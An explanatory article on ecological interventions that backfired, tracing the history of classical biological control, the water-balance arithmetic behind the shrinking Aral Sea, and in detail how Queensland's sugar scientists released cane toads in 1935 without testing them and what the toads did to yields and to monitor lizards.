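# Ecological interventions by specialists that backfired, from cane toads to the Aral Sea

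## Background on biological control and large-scale irrigation

Specialists in farming and water management have several times changed an ecosystem to reach one practical goal and caused wider damage. In 1935, entomologists at Queensland's Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations, a research body cane farmers had lobbied for, released cane toads near Cairns to eat the beetles whose larvae fed on sugar cane roots. The toads had no appreciable effect on the beetles, according to the National Museum of Australia. They spread across northern Australia, and their poison kills many of the native predators that try to eat them.

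From the 1950s, Soviet planners diverted more and more water from the Amu Darya and the Syr Darya, the two rivers that feed the Aral Sea in Central Asia, to irrigate cotton and other crops. The Aral Sea was then the fourth-largest lake in the world by area. The irrigated land produced cotton, but the diversions caused the lake to lose most of its water.

Both groups had narrow objectives, which covered only a few of the things their actions affected, namely the sugar crop and the cotton harvest. All other consequences of their actions were side effects.

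### Classical biological control and its early successes

Biological control is the use of living organisms to reduce a pest. The toad release was a case of "classical" biological control, which Kenis, Hurley and colleagues define in *Classical biological control against insect pests of trees* (2017) as introducing a natural enemy from abroad with the aim of permanent control. Some years before the toads arrived, Queensland's chief entomologist, Robert Veitch, explained the reasoning to farmers in *Some Hawaiian Experiments in the Biological Control of Insect Pests*. Settlers had carried insects around the world along with their crop plants, often without the predators and parasites that kept those insects scarce at home. An insect of little importance in its own country could then ruin growers in another. The remedy was to find the missing enemies and bring them over too.

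Biological control became well known after a success in California. In 1887 the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect from Australia, threatened to destroy the state's young citrus industry. The US government's chief entomologist, Charles Riley, wanted a colleague, Albert Koebele, to look for the scale's natural enemies in Australia. Hoddle, in *Biological Control of Icerya purchasi with Rodolia cardinalis in the Galapagos*, describes how Riley got around a restriction on travel spending by sending Koebele to an exhibition in Melbourne as an official delegate. In October 1888 Koebele found a small red and black ladybird, the vedalia beetle, feeding on the scale in an Adelaide garden, and over the following months he sent 129 of them to Los Angeles. An entomologist there put them in a tent over a single infested tree and opened it in April 1889. By June growers had received 10,500 of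 the beetles' descendants from that orchard. The project cost $1,500, and about 18 months after it began the scale was no longer a serious pest. Part of the success was due to a parasitic fly that Koebele also sent, which controls the scale in the cooler coastal districts.

The vedalia beetle led other countries to make a series of similar importations, as Mills (1990) recounts in *Biological Control, a Century of Pest Management*. Several of the most admired protected sugar cane. According to Veitch, a leafhopper from Queensland was costing Hawaiian planters about £500,000 a year by 1902, until tiny wasps and later a bug, also from Queensland, cut the loss to almost nothing. A fly from the Dutch East Indies had much the same effect on a beetle borer that had been costing another £250,000.

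Queensland's own success with biological control was against prickly pears, American cacti that settlers had planted as hedges around their homesteads. By about 1925 the cacti had spread over at least 60 million acres (24 million hectares) of Queensland and New South Wales, half of it in dense stands, according to *The Conquest of Prickly Pear* (Dodd, 1941). Clearing them by machine or poison cost more than the land was worth. In 1920 three governments founded the Commonwealth Prickly-Pear Board, whose entomologists searched the Americas for insects that lived only on cacti. They found about 150 kinds, judged about 50 worth sending to Australia, and established 12 there. One was *Cactoblastis cactorum*, an Argentine moth whose caterpillars tunnel through the cactus pads and rot them from inside. The stock came from a single consignment of 2,750 eggs in 1925. The Board made its first trial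 releases in February and March 1926 and distributed some three billion eggs between 1928 and 1930.

In August 1930 Dodd saw unbroken prickly pear along 150 miles of the Moonie River, and two years later he found that nine-tenths of it had collapsed. He estimated that the two main species had been reduced by more than 95 per cent across Queensland. The National Museum of Australia gives lower figures for 1933, with 80 per cent of the infested land cleared in Queensland and 50 to 60 per cent in New South Wales. These estimates measure different things at different dates, and Dodd was judging a campaign he had led. But there is little doubt that the moth destroyed the cactus, because the cactus grew back when the moth ran out of food and starved in huge numbers in the early 1930s, then collapsed again when the moth recovered. According to the Queensland Government's *The prickly pear story*,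 the state had opened almost 7 million hectares of formerly infested land to 1,165 settlers by 1932.

By 1935 biological control had great prestige, most of all in Queensland, but that prestige rested on its most successful cases. Kenis and colleagues report that practitioners worldwide had introduced insect enemies against 588 insect pests by 2010 and brought 172 of them, fewer than a third, under control. Queensland's cane beetles were native, and Veitch had also cautioned that the method generally worked only against introduced pests. It was usually of little help against native ones, which already live among their natural enemies.

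### What practitioners tested before a release

Host specificity measures how few species a control organism can feed on or live in. An organism with low specificity is more likely to have non-target effects, meaning harm to species other than the pest.

The prickly pear entomologists tested carefully for specificity. In what they called starvation tests, an insect had to live on a plant of economic value or die. They rejected any species that bred on anything except prickly pear, even if it ate nothing else in the wild. The tests were meant to protect crops, not wild plants. This gap did no harm in Australia because the cactus family is native to the Americas, but it mattered later, when the moth reached the southeastern United States from the Caribbean and attacked native cacti.

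Such care was unusual, particularly with animals meant to eat other animals. Heimpel and Cock (2017) conclude in *Shifting paradigms in the history of classical biological control* that practitioners seldom considered the risk to native species before the 1980s. Koebele's first shipment of vedalia beetles, for example, is dated November 30, 1888, six weeks after the discovery in Adelaide. That left little time for trials on other insects, and the Californians released the beetle without having established that it was safe. More than a century later, before releasing the same beetle in the Galápagos, researchers kept it in quarantine and offered it 16 other insect species. It proved very safe, since its larvae could not complete their development on any prey but the scale.

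Some early practitioners of biological control preferred generalist predators, which eat many kinds of prey. Hajek, Hurley and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Exotic biological control agents*: a generalist can live on other food when the pest is scarce, so it is still in the area when the pest returns. The cane toad is a generalist predator.

A comparison that Heimpel and Cock take from earlier ecologists shows the drawback of generalists. A specialist such as the vedalia beetle depends on its pest, so its own numbers fall when it succeeds. A generalist's numbers need not fall, because it can eat other species. This broader diet sustains it between pest outbreaks but also puts those other species at risk.

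There were older warnings from the Caribbean, where people had released cane toads on some islands around 1830 and Indian mongooses in Jamaica in 1872 to protect sugar cane, before any scientists specialized in biological control. According to *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents*, a survey of Latin America and the Caribbean, both animals reduced pests, but the mongoose also ate reptiles, amphibians and ground-nesting birds, damaged crops and carried rabies. Veitch knew of the mongoose and thought the case for it was unproven.

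### Food webs and indirect effects

A food web is the network of feeding relationships among the species in a place. Because most species are linked to several others, a change in one can affect species that it neither eats nor is eaten by. An indirect effect is the effect one species has on another through a third.

In *On the Origin of Species* (reproduced on Darwin Online), Charles Darwin gave an example of how one species can affect another indirectly. Field mice destroy bumblebee nests, and cats eat mice. A naturalist, Colonel Newman, had found more of these nests near villages and small towns, which he attributed to the cats. Since some flowers, including red clover, depend on bumblebees for pollination, Darwin thought it credible that the number of cats in a district could determine how common those flowers were. Someone who studied only what cats eat would miss this effect.

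Darwin proposed this chain as plausible but did not measure it. Ecologists have since measured similar ones. Fish eat young dragonflies, and adult dragonflies hunt pollinating insects, so pollinators tend to avoid ponds without fish. WashU's *Fish in ponds benefit flowering plants* describes fieldwork that found plants beside ponds with fish were better pollinated.

How long a change lasts also matters. A hard frost that kills half the bees is a single shock, and the web may recover from it. Ecologists call a sustained change, such as a species added permanently or a river diverted every year, a press perturbation. Its effects have time to pass along many links. An introduced animal that breeds sustains the change without further human help, while a diversion lasts only as long as people keep taking the water.

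### Why a terminal lake shrinks

Most lakes have an outlet. When less water comes in, less flows out, and the level changes fairly little. A terminal lake has no outflow and loses water mainly by evaporation, so only a change in its surface area can compensate for a change in its inflow, as Langbein (1961) states in *Salinity and hydrology of closed lakes*. Such lakes occur only in dry regions, where evaporation exceeds rainfall.

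The arithmetic is short. Let *Q* be the volume of river water that arrives each year, *E* the depth of water that evaporates from the surface in a year, *P* the depth of rain that falls on it, and *A* the area of the lake. If groundwater is negligible, the lake holds steady when gains equal losses:

*Q* + *P* × *A* = *E* × *A*, and therefore *A* = *Q* / (*E* − *P*).

The following round numbers are only illustrative. If evaporation exceeds rainfall by one metre a year and the rivers bring in 50 cubic kilometres a year, the lake settles at an area of 50,000 square kilometres. If irrigation then removes half the inflow, the lake loses 25 cubic kilometres more than it gains in the first year, and its level drops by about half a metre. As the lake's surface shrinks, less water evaporates, until the area settles at 25,000 square kilometres. The shape of the lake bed determines how far the level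 drops before that happens.

How much irrigation reduces a lake's inflow depends on consumptive withdrawal, the water that people take from a river and do not return to it. Some irrigation water drains back to the river and can still reach the lake, but the water that evaporates from canals and fields or through the crop's leaves does not.

Rivers carry dissolved salts into a terminal lake and evaporation leaves them there, so halving the water doubles the salinity if the amount of dissolved salt stays the same. Langbein found salinities in closed lakes from under 1 per cent to over 25 per cent by weight. Some salt settles in bays or sediments, however, and wind can carry some away.

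A hydrologist with decent figures for flow and evaporation can therefore predict roughly how far a diversion will shrink a terminal lake. Predicting the effects on fish, soils and people along the shore requires more than the water-balance equation.

### Unforeseen and accepted side effects

A side effect is unforeseen if the decision-makers did not predict it, and accepted if they predicted it and judged it worth the gain. Better research might have prevented unforeseen side effects, but it would not have prevented accepted ones, where the disagreement is over what the decision-makers valued and whose losses they counted.

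Whether harm counts as foreseen depends on what the people in charge expected. If they disbelieved an outside critic's warning, they still did not foresee the harm, though they had less excuse. A single project can cause both foreseen and unforeseen harm. A planner might knowingly accept the loss of a fishery but have no idea that the dry lake bed would give off salty dust.

Five questions apply to every case. The first is whether the intervention reached its goal, because damage from a project that rescued an industry should be judged differently from damage from one that achieved nothing. Prickly pear control shows that an intervention with a narrow objective can succeed, at least in the country that pursued it. Even then, the specialists could foresee little of the outcome. The Board had hoped that several insects together would slow the cactus, and by Dodd's account nobody expected one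 moth to destroy it.

The next two questions are whether anyone predicted the harm and whether anyone tested for it. They need separate answers because people may predict a harm without testing for it, and a test may miss a harm because nobody thought to include the species concerned. The fourth question is who decided, and especially whether the people who stood to gain also judged the risk. The last is whether anyone could undo the result. A government can in principle close a canal, but it cannot recall cane toads once they are released, and in 2010 the Australian Government thought it unlikely that there would ever be a way to control them nationwide.

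### What each kind of evidence can show

Archives hold the best evidence of what decision-makers knew and expected, because letters and minutes were written before anyone knew the outcome. They are weaker evidence of motive. For example, the historian Peter Griggs could only speculate that success against prickly pear encouraged the sugar scientists to try the toad. Later recollections, like Dodd's lecture, tend to favour the people who give them.

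Field measurements can show what happened to crops, wildlife or water only if someone measured the same things beforehand. To establish the cause, researchers also need a comparison. Sometimes they set one up, as when they caged branches to keep out the enemies of the cottony cushion scale and saw the scale multiply. Other comparisons, called natural experiments, arise by accident. One occurred in the 1940s, when Californian growers sprayed DDT. The spraying disrupted the vedalia beetle's control of the scale, and the scale came back.

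Surveys of many releases can show whether a famous disaster is typical. But Hajek and colleagues point out that practitioners have seldom checked properly for harm after a release, so a low count of harmful releases does not necessarily mean that little harm occurred. The count also depends on what qualifies as a harmful introduction. Heimpel and Cock, for example, leave the cactus moth's damage in the United States off their list because nobody deliberately introduced the moth there.

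Ecological theory can explain why some outcomes are hard to predict and others, such as the area of a terminal lake, are fairly easy, but it cannot establish what officials in Queensland or Moscow had in mind. In simulations, researchers can give many people the same ecosystem to manage and watch where they go wrong, which is impossible with a real lake or cane field. But a simulated ecosystem contains only the links its programmers included, and participants know their decisions won't harm any living thing.

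## How Queensland's sugar scientists came to release cane toads

### The white grub problem

By the 1880s, about twenty years after Queensland farmers began growing sugar cane commercially, white grubs were causing them serious losses. The grubs are the root-eating larvae of up to 13 species of cane beetle, according to PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia*, a factsheet from an Australian research centre on invasive species. The state government founded the Bureau of Sugar Experiment Stations in 1900, and by 1935 the Bureau's entomologists had been working on the beetles for around 25 years.

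Edmund Jarvis, one of those entomologists, wrote in *The Control of Root-eating Scarabaeid Grubs in Queensland Cane-Fields* in 1928 that the worst pest was the greyback beetle. The female lays her eggs a foot or more underground, and the grubs grow to about two inches long. Infested cane turns yellow in May and June and, in bad cases, falls over.

The Bureau tested its remedies against untreated cane. In 1915 Jarvis began experiments with paradichlorobenzene, a crystalline chemical whose heavy vapour sinks through the soil and kills the grubs. Field plots followed in the 1920s. At Woree, near Cairns, the Bureau's staff injected small doses along both sides of the cane rows and left an adjoining plot of similar size untreated. A sugar company weighed both harvests and found that the treated plot yielded about 27 tons of cane an acre and the untreated one about 14. In a separate trial, Jarvis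 checked that the chemical did not harm the crop. He injected it beside 48 young plants and compared them over several months with untreated rows on either side.

Cost was an obstacle. In 1928, treating an acre cost £4 10s for most crops, including labour. Another fumigant, carbon bisulphide, could kill 70 to 95 per cent of the grubs, but it might do little if the farmer injected it into soil that was too dry or porous. Some districts paid people to shake greybacks out of the trees in the early morning, at sixpence to a shilling per pound (about 272 beetles). The Bureau also tried parasitic fungi, native insects and changes in cultivation. According to PestSmart, some of its methods were promising but too expensive or hard to obtain, and others did not work. An animal that bred unaided and ate beetles was appealing because it would do so at no cost.

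### The evidence from Puerto Rico

Puerto Rico had white grubs too, the larvae of its own May beetles. Agricultural officials brought cane toads to the island from Barbados in 1920 and from Jamaica a few years later, and by the early 1930s the toads were extremely common. Raquel Dexter then measured the stomach contents of 300 toads from 18 places in the lowland cane districts and presented the results in 1932. George Wolcott, an entomologist at the island's agricultural experiment station, later summarised her figures in *What the Giant Surinam Toad, Bufo marinus L., Is Eating Now*. The table is based on his summary and includes his comments on what each item meant to growers.

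| Food | Share of all food, by bulk | Importance to cane growers |
|---|---|---|
| Scarab beetles, all kinds | 43.3% | Pests and harmless species together |
| May beetles (part of the above) | Over a quarter | Adults of the white grubs |
| A rough black beetle, *Ligyrus* (part of the above) | 12.0% | Harmless |
| Millipedes | A quarter | Very little |
| Weevils | A sixth | Mostly a species whose grubs bore into cane roots |
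| A wasp, *Campsomeris dorsata* | 5.1% | Parasite of the rough black beetle |
| Mole crickets | A fortieth | Pest of young plants |

The study was sound research on diet. It showed that toads in Puerto Rican cane fields ate many adult beetles of the pest species, along with much else. It could not show that they reduced the pest's numbers, because stomach contents don't reveal how many beetles were left. One root-boring weevil made up an eighth of the toads' food, yet Wolcott, in *The Changed Status of Some Insect Pests in Puerto Rico*, judged in 1933 that it was almost as common as ever.

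The evidence that May beetles had declined came from the fields. Wolcott recalled that fifteen or twenty years earlier, the grubs had often stripped nearly mature cane of its roots so completely that a person could easily pull up the stalks. Now they rarely did serious damage, and almost all growers had stopped collecting them by hand. In *The Present Status of White Grub Parasites in Puerto Rico* (1934), he added that growers on the south coast could again let a new crop sprout from the old roots after harvest, where before they had needed to plough and replant. He held the toad "almost entirely responsible".

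The press was less restrained. In June 1934, *Science News* ran "Giant Toad Kills Grubs; Saves Puerto Rican Sugar", and *Nature* published an item the same year titled "Toads save sugar crop".

### Other explanations for the fall in grubs

Puerto Rico's cane fields had changed in other ways during the same years. In the 1933 paper, Wolcott mentioned that growers were ploughing deeper, preparing the land better and planting more vigorous varieties of cane with stronger, faster-growing roots. He called these factors minor but offered no measurements to support this. He also attributed fluctuations in several other pests to hurricanes in 1928 and 1932.

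Stronger roots could have reduced the damage from a given number of grubs, and deeper ploughing could have killed more of them. Since these changes came at about the same time as the toads, comparing the fields before and after cannot separate their effects from the toads', a problem statisticians call confounding. The Bureau's method at Woree, which compared a treated plot with an untreated one beside it, avoids this problem, but Wolcott described no cane fields that had been kept free of toads.

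Weather is another possible cause of the beetles' decline. According to González-Orellana in *Of Toads and May beetles*, W. J. Freeland argued in 1984 that extreme wet and dry seasons between 1930 and 1936 were responsible and the toads were not. González-Orellana considers the data too poor to settle the matter. Wolcott was already reporting the near disappearance of the grubs in 1933, so only the earlier seasons could have contributed to it.

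A few rough comparisons suggest that the toads reduced beetle numbers. In Puerta de Tierra, a built-up part of San Juan, heavy traffic and a shortage of pools had almost eliminated the toads. In the summer of 1934, Wolcott saw five times as many *Campsomeris* wasps there as anywhere on the south coast, presumably because the black beetles they live on had survived. A luminous click beetle had become scarce in the lowlands, where toads were common, but remained plentiful in the mountains, where toads were uncommon. However, neither beetle was the cane pest, and the places also differed in other ways.

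Wolcott never stopped crediting the toad with controlling May beetles, but he did change his mind about how long that control would last. After examining toad droppings from the experiment station's lawn in 1935 and 1936, he concluded that toads were coming to eat May beetles even more exclusively, which would make control more permanent. This evidence was weak, since 201 of the 207 May beetles he counted came from droppings collected in six days of one April. Wolcott and Martorell still credited the toad some years later in *The Seasonal Cycle of Insect Abundance in Puerto Rican Cane Fields*, but they had also recorded local outbreaks in which beetles ate half the foliage of the young cane. By December 1950 Wolcott, in *Control of the Soil-Inhabiting Grubs of Puerto Rico*, was recommending new insecticides against the grubs.

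Wolcott's final account, *Biological Control of the Pustule Scale in Puerto Rico*, dates from the 1950s and draws on his 1950 study of the rise and fall of the white grub. He wrote that control in the coastal cane fields had been total for 12 or 15 years. Millions of toads then starved for lack of insects, and the insects began to increase again because few toads were left to control them.

The toads probably did reduce May beetles in Puerto Rico, though nobody can say by how much. Queensland's scientists could not have known in 1935 that the control would fail. But Wolcott had published his list of other changes two years earlier, and in the same paper he had declined to predict whether the fall in grubs would last.

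### How the Bureau adopted the toad

Dexter read her paper at the 1932 congress of the International Society of Sugar Cane Technologists in Puerto Rico. Cyril Pemberton, an entomologist who worked for Hawaii's sugar planters, chaired the session. The paper impressed him so much that he took toads home to Honolulu. *Toad Army Lands* (Miller, 2012), a State Library of Queensland article that reprints newspaper reports of the time, gives the number as 154. Arthur Bell, a plant pathologist from the Queensland Bureau, also attended the congress and reported favourably on the toad when he returned.

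Miller reprints a report from *The Queenslander* on a conference where cane growers considered the proposal to import the toad. Its supporters expected it to be very effective against the greyback and probably useful against weevils, army worms and mole crickets. They also valued its toughness, since it lived from Mexico to Argentina and from sea level to 6,000 feet, and had adapted well to the tropical countries that had imported it. They saw no evidence that it would do harm in Queensland. The plan was to breed toads at Meringa, the Bureau's experiment farm near Gordonvale, and release the first generation in the surrounding district. If the toads would not breed in captivity, the Bureau would release the imported ones instead, and the plan as reported included no feeding trial in either case.

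The supporters also argued that the toad would eat very few beneficial insects, because it feeds at night and most of them are active by day. Dexter's paper, the main scientific evidence for the toad, should have raised doubts about this. A twentieth of her toads' food was a parasitic wasp, and Wolcott's field notes from 1934 describe the females of that wasp visiting flowers only in the morning.

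Reginald Mungomery, the Bureau entomologist who brought the toads to Australia, understood the general danger. In 1934 he wrote in the growers' quarterly bulletin that biological control had a long record of hopeful attempts that failed. He warned that such a project needed "the most mature consideration" because a mistake could have disastrous results through "the upsetting of the whole biological balance". *Unwelcome and unpredictable* (Shine and Phillips, 2014), a history of the cane toad in Australia, opens with this passage.

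About a year later, Mungomery was in Honolulu. On the night of 1 June 1935, he, Pemberton and Pemberton's colleague Harry Dennison drove from lawn to lawn in the suburbs and caught 102 toads, half of them female, according to the Queensland Historical Atlas. Mungomery packed the toads in damp wood shavings, sailed two days later and reached Gordonvale on 22 June with 101 of them alive. A junior entomologist, James Buzacott, had built an eight-sided pen of wire netting around a concrete pond, and the toads laid eggs there on 1 July. On 19 August, Mungomery and Buzacott released 2,400 toads at sites around Gordonvale.

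Nothing in the record explains how Mungomery reconciled this with his warning. He may have thought that the matter had already received mature consideration in Puerto Rico and Hawaii. PestSmart describes him as convinced that the toad was the answer because it had reportedly solved similar problems in both places and in the Philippines. But Hawaii had had toads for only about three years. His 1934 article shows that he had thought about the risk of upsetting an ecosystem.

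### What the Bureau did not test

In *Entomology in the Service of the State* (2005), a study of the campaign against cane beetles, the historian Peter Griggs found no evidence that the Bureau's entomologists had tested before the release whether the toads ate Queensland's beetles. He writes that the caution of their earlier work was "completely forgotten when it came to the cane toad" (quoted by PestSmart).

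The Queensland beetles were different species from the Puerto Rican one and had different habits, as the Rockhampton *Morning Bulletin* explained in a 1935 article reprinted by Miller. The Puerto Rican beetle reportedly fed in trees at night and returned to the soil early each morning, so toads had a chance to catch it on the ground every day. A greyback comes out of the soil, flies to the trees and usually stays there for about 14 days before returning to lay eggs. A toad could expect to meet it on the ground about twice in that period, once when it emerged and once when it returned. For most of the rest of its life, the insect is an egg, grub or pupa under the soil.

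Jarvis's 1928 paper supports this. It describes greybacks resting in the foliage in the early morning, which is why collectors had to shake the trees. It also notes that the beetles bred freely across vast tracts of uncultivated country. Even if toads had cleared a cane field, more beetles would have come in from outside.

None of this made failure certain. The root-boring weevils in Puerto Rico also lived in trees as adults, and Dexter's toads had eaten plenty of them. Somebody needed to find out whether the toad would work in Queensland. The *Morning Bulletin* recognised that success depended on how long the beetle spent within the toad's reach, but it expected observation to show this once the toad was established in numbers, by which time nobody could have removed it.

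The Bureau could have run a simple feeding trial if it had waited about three months. It had a pen built to prevent escapes and knew how to collect greybacks by the pound. But by Jarvis's calendar greybacks begin to fly in about November, so in August there were none on the wing for the toads to eat. A pen trial would have shown only whether toads ate greybacks that could not get away, and the Bureau would still have had to watch how often toads and greybacks met in the field. Mungomery did not publish his survey of the toad's feeding habits, with notes on its progress in Queensland, until 1936.

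The Bureau did not study the likely effects on wildlife either, although relevant facts were available. At a second sugar congress, held in Brisbane soon after the first release, Mungomery read a paper on breeding toads in captivity. He said one advantage of a pen was that it kept out snakes, birds and other animals that were sure to eat the eggs, tadpoles or toads. He was concerned about losing toads and evidently did not ask what would happen to the snakes, although toad-catchers knew to avoid the poison glands on the toads' backs.

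Officials looked into some possible harms, mostly to people and farm animals. In 1938 Queensland's agriculture minister, Frank Bulcock, maintained that careful inquiries before the import had found no danger to human life. In 1947 his former department assured graziers that the toads would not pollute water or endanger livestock, and reported that toads had shared pens with hens for long periods without harming them. These checks, like the starvation tests on prickly pear insects, covered farmers' property.

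### The ban and its reversal

Walter Froggatt, the retired chief entomologist of New South Wales, made the first well-known objection. His friend Pemberton had spoken enthusiastically to him about the release while passing through Sydney on his way home from the Brisbane congress. Froggatt wrote that the toad had no enemies, ate anything and bred all year, and that it "may become as great a pest as the rabbit or cactus". He also lobbied the Commonwealth Department of Health, which could restrict further releases.

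He warned about how abundant the toad would become and how much it would eat. The part of his warning that later writers quote does not predict that native predators would die from eating it. Still, his warning was correct, he had no stake in sugar, and he relied on facts that the toad's supporters accepted. They too had described the toad as an adaptable animal with a broad diet, but they considered those traits advantages.

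Other scientists dismissed him. One called his views "decidedly pessimistic", and another accused him of "an incurable bias", according to an article in The Conversation that draws on government documents from the period. Beekeepers had also worried about the toad from the start.

The Department of Health sided with Froggatt, and its director-general, Dr. Cumpston, banned further releases of toads. PestSmart dates the ban to December 1935, but he must have announced it slightly earlier, because the *Sydney Morning Herald* reported the cane growers' protests on 29 November. The growers complained that they had put much time and money into the toads and that federal authorities had not objected to the import. They also pointed out that thousands of young toads were already loose around Gordonvale and Innisfail. The ban could limit where people took the toad next, but it came too late to prevent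 a wild population.

The Bureau took the matter to Bulcock, who recommended the toad to the Queensland premier, William Forgan Smith. Forgan Smith then wrote to the prime minister, Joseph Lyons. Newspapers in Brisbane and Sydney also supported the toad. Lyons overruled the Department of Health, and in September 1936 the Bureau released thousands more young toads near Gordonvale. Releases followed across the rest of the sugar districts. Accounts of the reversal describe lobbying but don't mention a new trial or a risk assessment.

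### Two readings of the decision

Nigel Turvey, an environmental scientist and forester who found many of the official documents in Brisbane, thinks that blaming the scientists is "too easy". They were the best in their field and believed they were doing the right thing, he says in Charles Darwin University's *Cane toad book warns of unintended consequences*. The publisher's summary of his book *Cane Toads* (2013) describes people so committed to solving the industry's problem that they were blinkered to the possible harm. According to the article in The Conversation, they had the support of a published paper, international scientific review, Australia's national science council, the industry and both governments. On this reading, the consensus did the damage because it discouraged people from asking whether the toad was suitable.

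Griggs's finding leads to a harsher judgement, because the Bureau should be judged by the standard it set in its own fumigant trials. Its staff required less evidence to release cane toads, which they could not withdraw, than they had required for a chemical that evaporated.

The two readings are partly compatible. Griggs identifies what the Bureau left out, and Turvey offers a reason why able people left it out. They disagree about how far the consensus excuses the omission, and here the order of events counts against Turvey. The premier and the prime minister intervened in 1936, at the urging of the Bureau's side, so their support cannot have misled Mungomery at the time of the first release in August 1935.

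The scientific endorsements were also less independent than they appear when listed. Pemberton chaired the session where Dexter spoke, took the toad to Hawaii, helped Mungomery catch his stock and then commended the release to Froggatt. Bell had learned of the toad on the same trip to Puerto Rico. Much of the agreement went back to that one island, where the toads had arrived at about the same time as new cane and deeper ploughing.

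Turvey's reading is more convincing on the harm to wildlife. The Bureau's usual methods were designed to protect a crop. Had its staff followed them, they would probably have discovered that the toad was a poor control for greybacks, which might have been enough to stop the project. The Bureau alone was responsible for that omission. But even the usual methods would not have had staff check for harm to native predators such as snakes. Few practitioners anywhere did so at the time, and the success against prickly pear had given Queenslanders no reason to start. The harm to predators was therefore an unforeseen side effect, and a failure of the whole field as much as of the Bureau.

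Nobody outside the sugar industry was responsible for checking whether the toad was safe before the first release. The Bureau's entomologists both promoted the toad and judged its safety. When the Department of Health later imposed a ban, the entomologists treated it as an obstacle to remove.

The Bureau was slow to discuss the result. In 1947 Bell, by then its director, conceded that the toad had not been much use against cane beetles, though he praised it for destroying other pests. In 1950 the Bureau published a history of its first fifty years. Miller found that Mungomery's chapter on insects does not mention the toad.

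## What the toads did to sugar yields and to wildlife

### Sugar production after the release

Nobody properly evaluated the toads' effect on the cane beetles for 85 years after the release. In *A famous failure*, Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) compared sugar production before and after the toads arrived and found no significant increase.

The toads may still have helped the crop modestly, because "no significant increase" means that any rise was too small to tell apart from ordinary variation. Sugar output also depends on weather, cane varieties and fertiliser, so comparing years before and after the toads arrived has the same weakness in Queensland as it had in Puerto Rico. And sugar output is only an indirect measure of the toads' effect on beetles. But the Bureau's supporters had expected the toad to be very effective, and a benefit that large should have been visible in the harvests.

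Shine and colleagues suggest that the toads ate some pests but cancelled the gain through their effects on other animals. Toads eat native ants that prey on the beetles, and they poison monitor lizards, large native reptiles that also eat beetles. They may also have increased the numbers of crop-eating rodents, which can eat toads without ill effect.

Shine and colleagues measured sugar production, but they inferred the three routes that might explain why it did not rise, and they qualify each with "possibly". *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads* (Pettit, Crowther and colleagues, 2021), a survey of lizards and small mammals, gives little support to two of the routes. On the east coast, where Queensland grows its cane, the local forest monitor and small mammals were about as common at sites with toads as at sites without them. These results don't refute either route,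 because the survey covered bushland and the areas around campsites, not cane fields, and counted small mammals of every kind. In addition, a second species of monitor, which toads do kill in large numbers, lives in parts of north-eastern Queensland.

A simpler explanation than the three routes is that toads and greyback beetles seldom meet. If the toads' direct benefit was close to zero, there was little for ants, lizards or rodents to cancel.

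Insecticides eventually controlled the grubs. Live Science's *Everyone Agreed* dates modern insecticides to the 1940s, and late in that decade Queensland growers began treating their soil with benzene hexachloride. Any later improvement in the harvest could have come from the chemical, so only about a dozen years of harvests, including several during the war, could show the toads' own effect.

### How the poison kills

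Cane toads are poisonous from egg to adult. Their toxins, called bufadienolides, block a molecular pump that moves sodium out of animal cells and potassium into them. Heart muscle needs this pump to keep a steady beat, so a predator that swallows enough toxin can die of heart failure. Pettit, Ward-Fear and Shine (2020), in *Choose your meals carefully*, note that even a long-dead toad retains enough toxin to kill.

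In the toad's native range, many groups of predators have evolved resistance to its poison, which takes only a tiny genetic change. Australia has no native toads, so its predators did not benefit from such a change. Monitor lizards had even lost their resistance. In a 2013 paper cited by Shine and Phillips, Ujvari and colleagues traced this loss to a mutation of four base pairs, the units of DNA, during the lizards' long isolation in Australia.

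The animals most at risk were therefore large predators that ate frogs and had no reason to avoid toads. The toads harmed them by being eaten, which is an unusual non-target effect for a biological control animal. People normally worry about what such an animal will eat, as Froggatt did.

### Two monitor lizards with different fates

The yellow-spotted monitor, a lizard that can reach two metres and seven kilograms, lives across tropical northern Australia. Pettit and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which its numbers fell by more than 90 per cent after toads arrived. The best evidence that toads caused the declines, and not something else such as a run of bad seasons, comes from an experiment in which researchers taught some wild monitors to avoid toads before the invasion reached them. The trained lizards survived better, which they would not have done if something else had been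 killing the population.

Those studies followed the lizards for only a few years. To find out whether the populations recovered, Pettit counted monitors at 45 sites, some still free of toads and others occupied for up to 80 years. Twenty-four sites lay across the tropics and had yellow-spotted monitors. The other 21 lay along the east coast and had lace monitors, a related species that can reach 14 kilograms. At each site Pettit made fifteen one-hour searches over five days and set eight baited cameras. Because toads had reached the sites at different times, comparing the sites could stand in for watching one site for 80 years.

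Yellow-spotted monitors were scarce wherever toads had arrived and showed no sign of recovery at most of the long-invaded sites. Lace monitors were largely unaffected. Their numbers were lower at sites that toads had occupied for an intermediate period, but not at the most recently or longest occupied sites, a pattern that is hard to attribute to toads. This finding was more hopeful than earlier work in northern New South Wales, which had reported fewer lace monitors in areas with toads.

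In a companion study, Pettit offered wild lizards of both species a choice between a toad leg and harmless food such as chicken necks, eggs or sardines. The table combines the main results of the two studies, except for the row on second helpings, which comes from earlier trials by other researchers.

| | Yellow-spotted monitor | Lace monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Usual habitat | Open floodplains and riverbanks | Forest, often far from water |
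| Small mammals seen per survey | 0.14 | 1.7 |
| Lizards that ate a toad leg, at sites without toads | 60% | 60% |
| Lizards that ate a toad leg, at sites with toads | None | None |
| Lizards new to toads that ate a second one | All | None |
| Numbers once toads had arrived | Fell at once and mostly stayed low | No significant change |

The two species reacted to their first toad in the same way, so initial caution cannot explain why they fared differently. The lace monitor seems to learn faster. It also meets fewer toads, because it hunts in trees and dry forest, whereas the yellow-spotted monitor hunts beside water. Late in the dry season, yellow-spotted monitors and toads crowd around the same shrinking pools.

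Food may matter too. Small mammals have almost disappeared from much of tropical Australia, probably because of cats, farming and changes in fire, and a hungry lizard has more reason to try a toad. Yellow-spotted monitors tend to have held on in places with other food. One is beside a commercial fish farm, and at two others the lizards dig up sea-turtle eggs on the beach. Pettit and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. Yellow-spotted monitors are also still abundant in parts of the north-west that toads have not reached, even though the survey found few small mammals there too, which counts against the food explanation.

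The bait trials produced usable results from only 28 lace monitors and 43 yellow-spotted monitors, but the contrast between sites with and without toads was stark. The trials can't show how the lizards came to refuse toads. A young monitor may eat a small toad, fall ill and avoid toads from then on, or it may inherit its caution from parents that survived. Either way, the change in behaviour explains why Australian monitors have not evolved resistance to the poison, since resistance doesn't benefit a lizard that never eats toads.

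Both species have been able to live alongside toads by avoiding them, but the yellow-spotted monitor has so far not returned to its former numbers at most of the invaded sites in the tropics.

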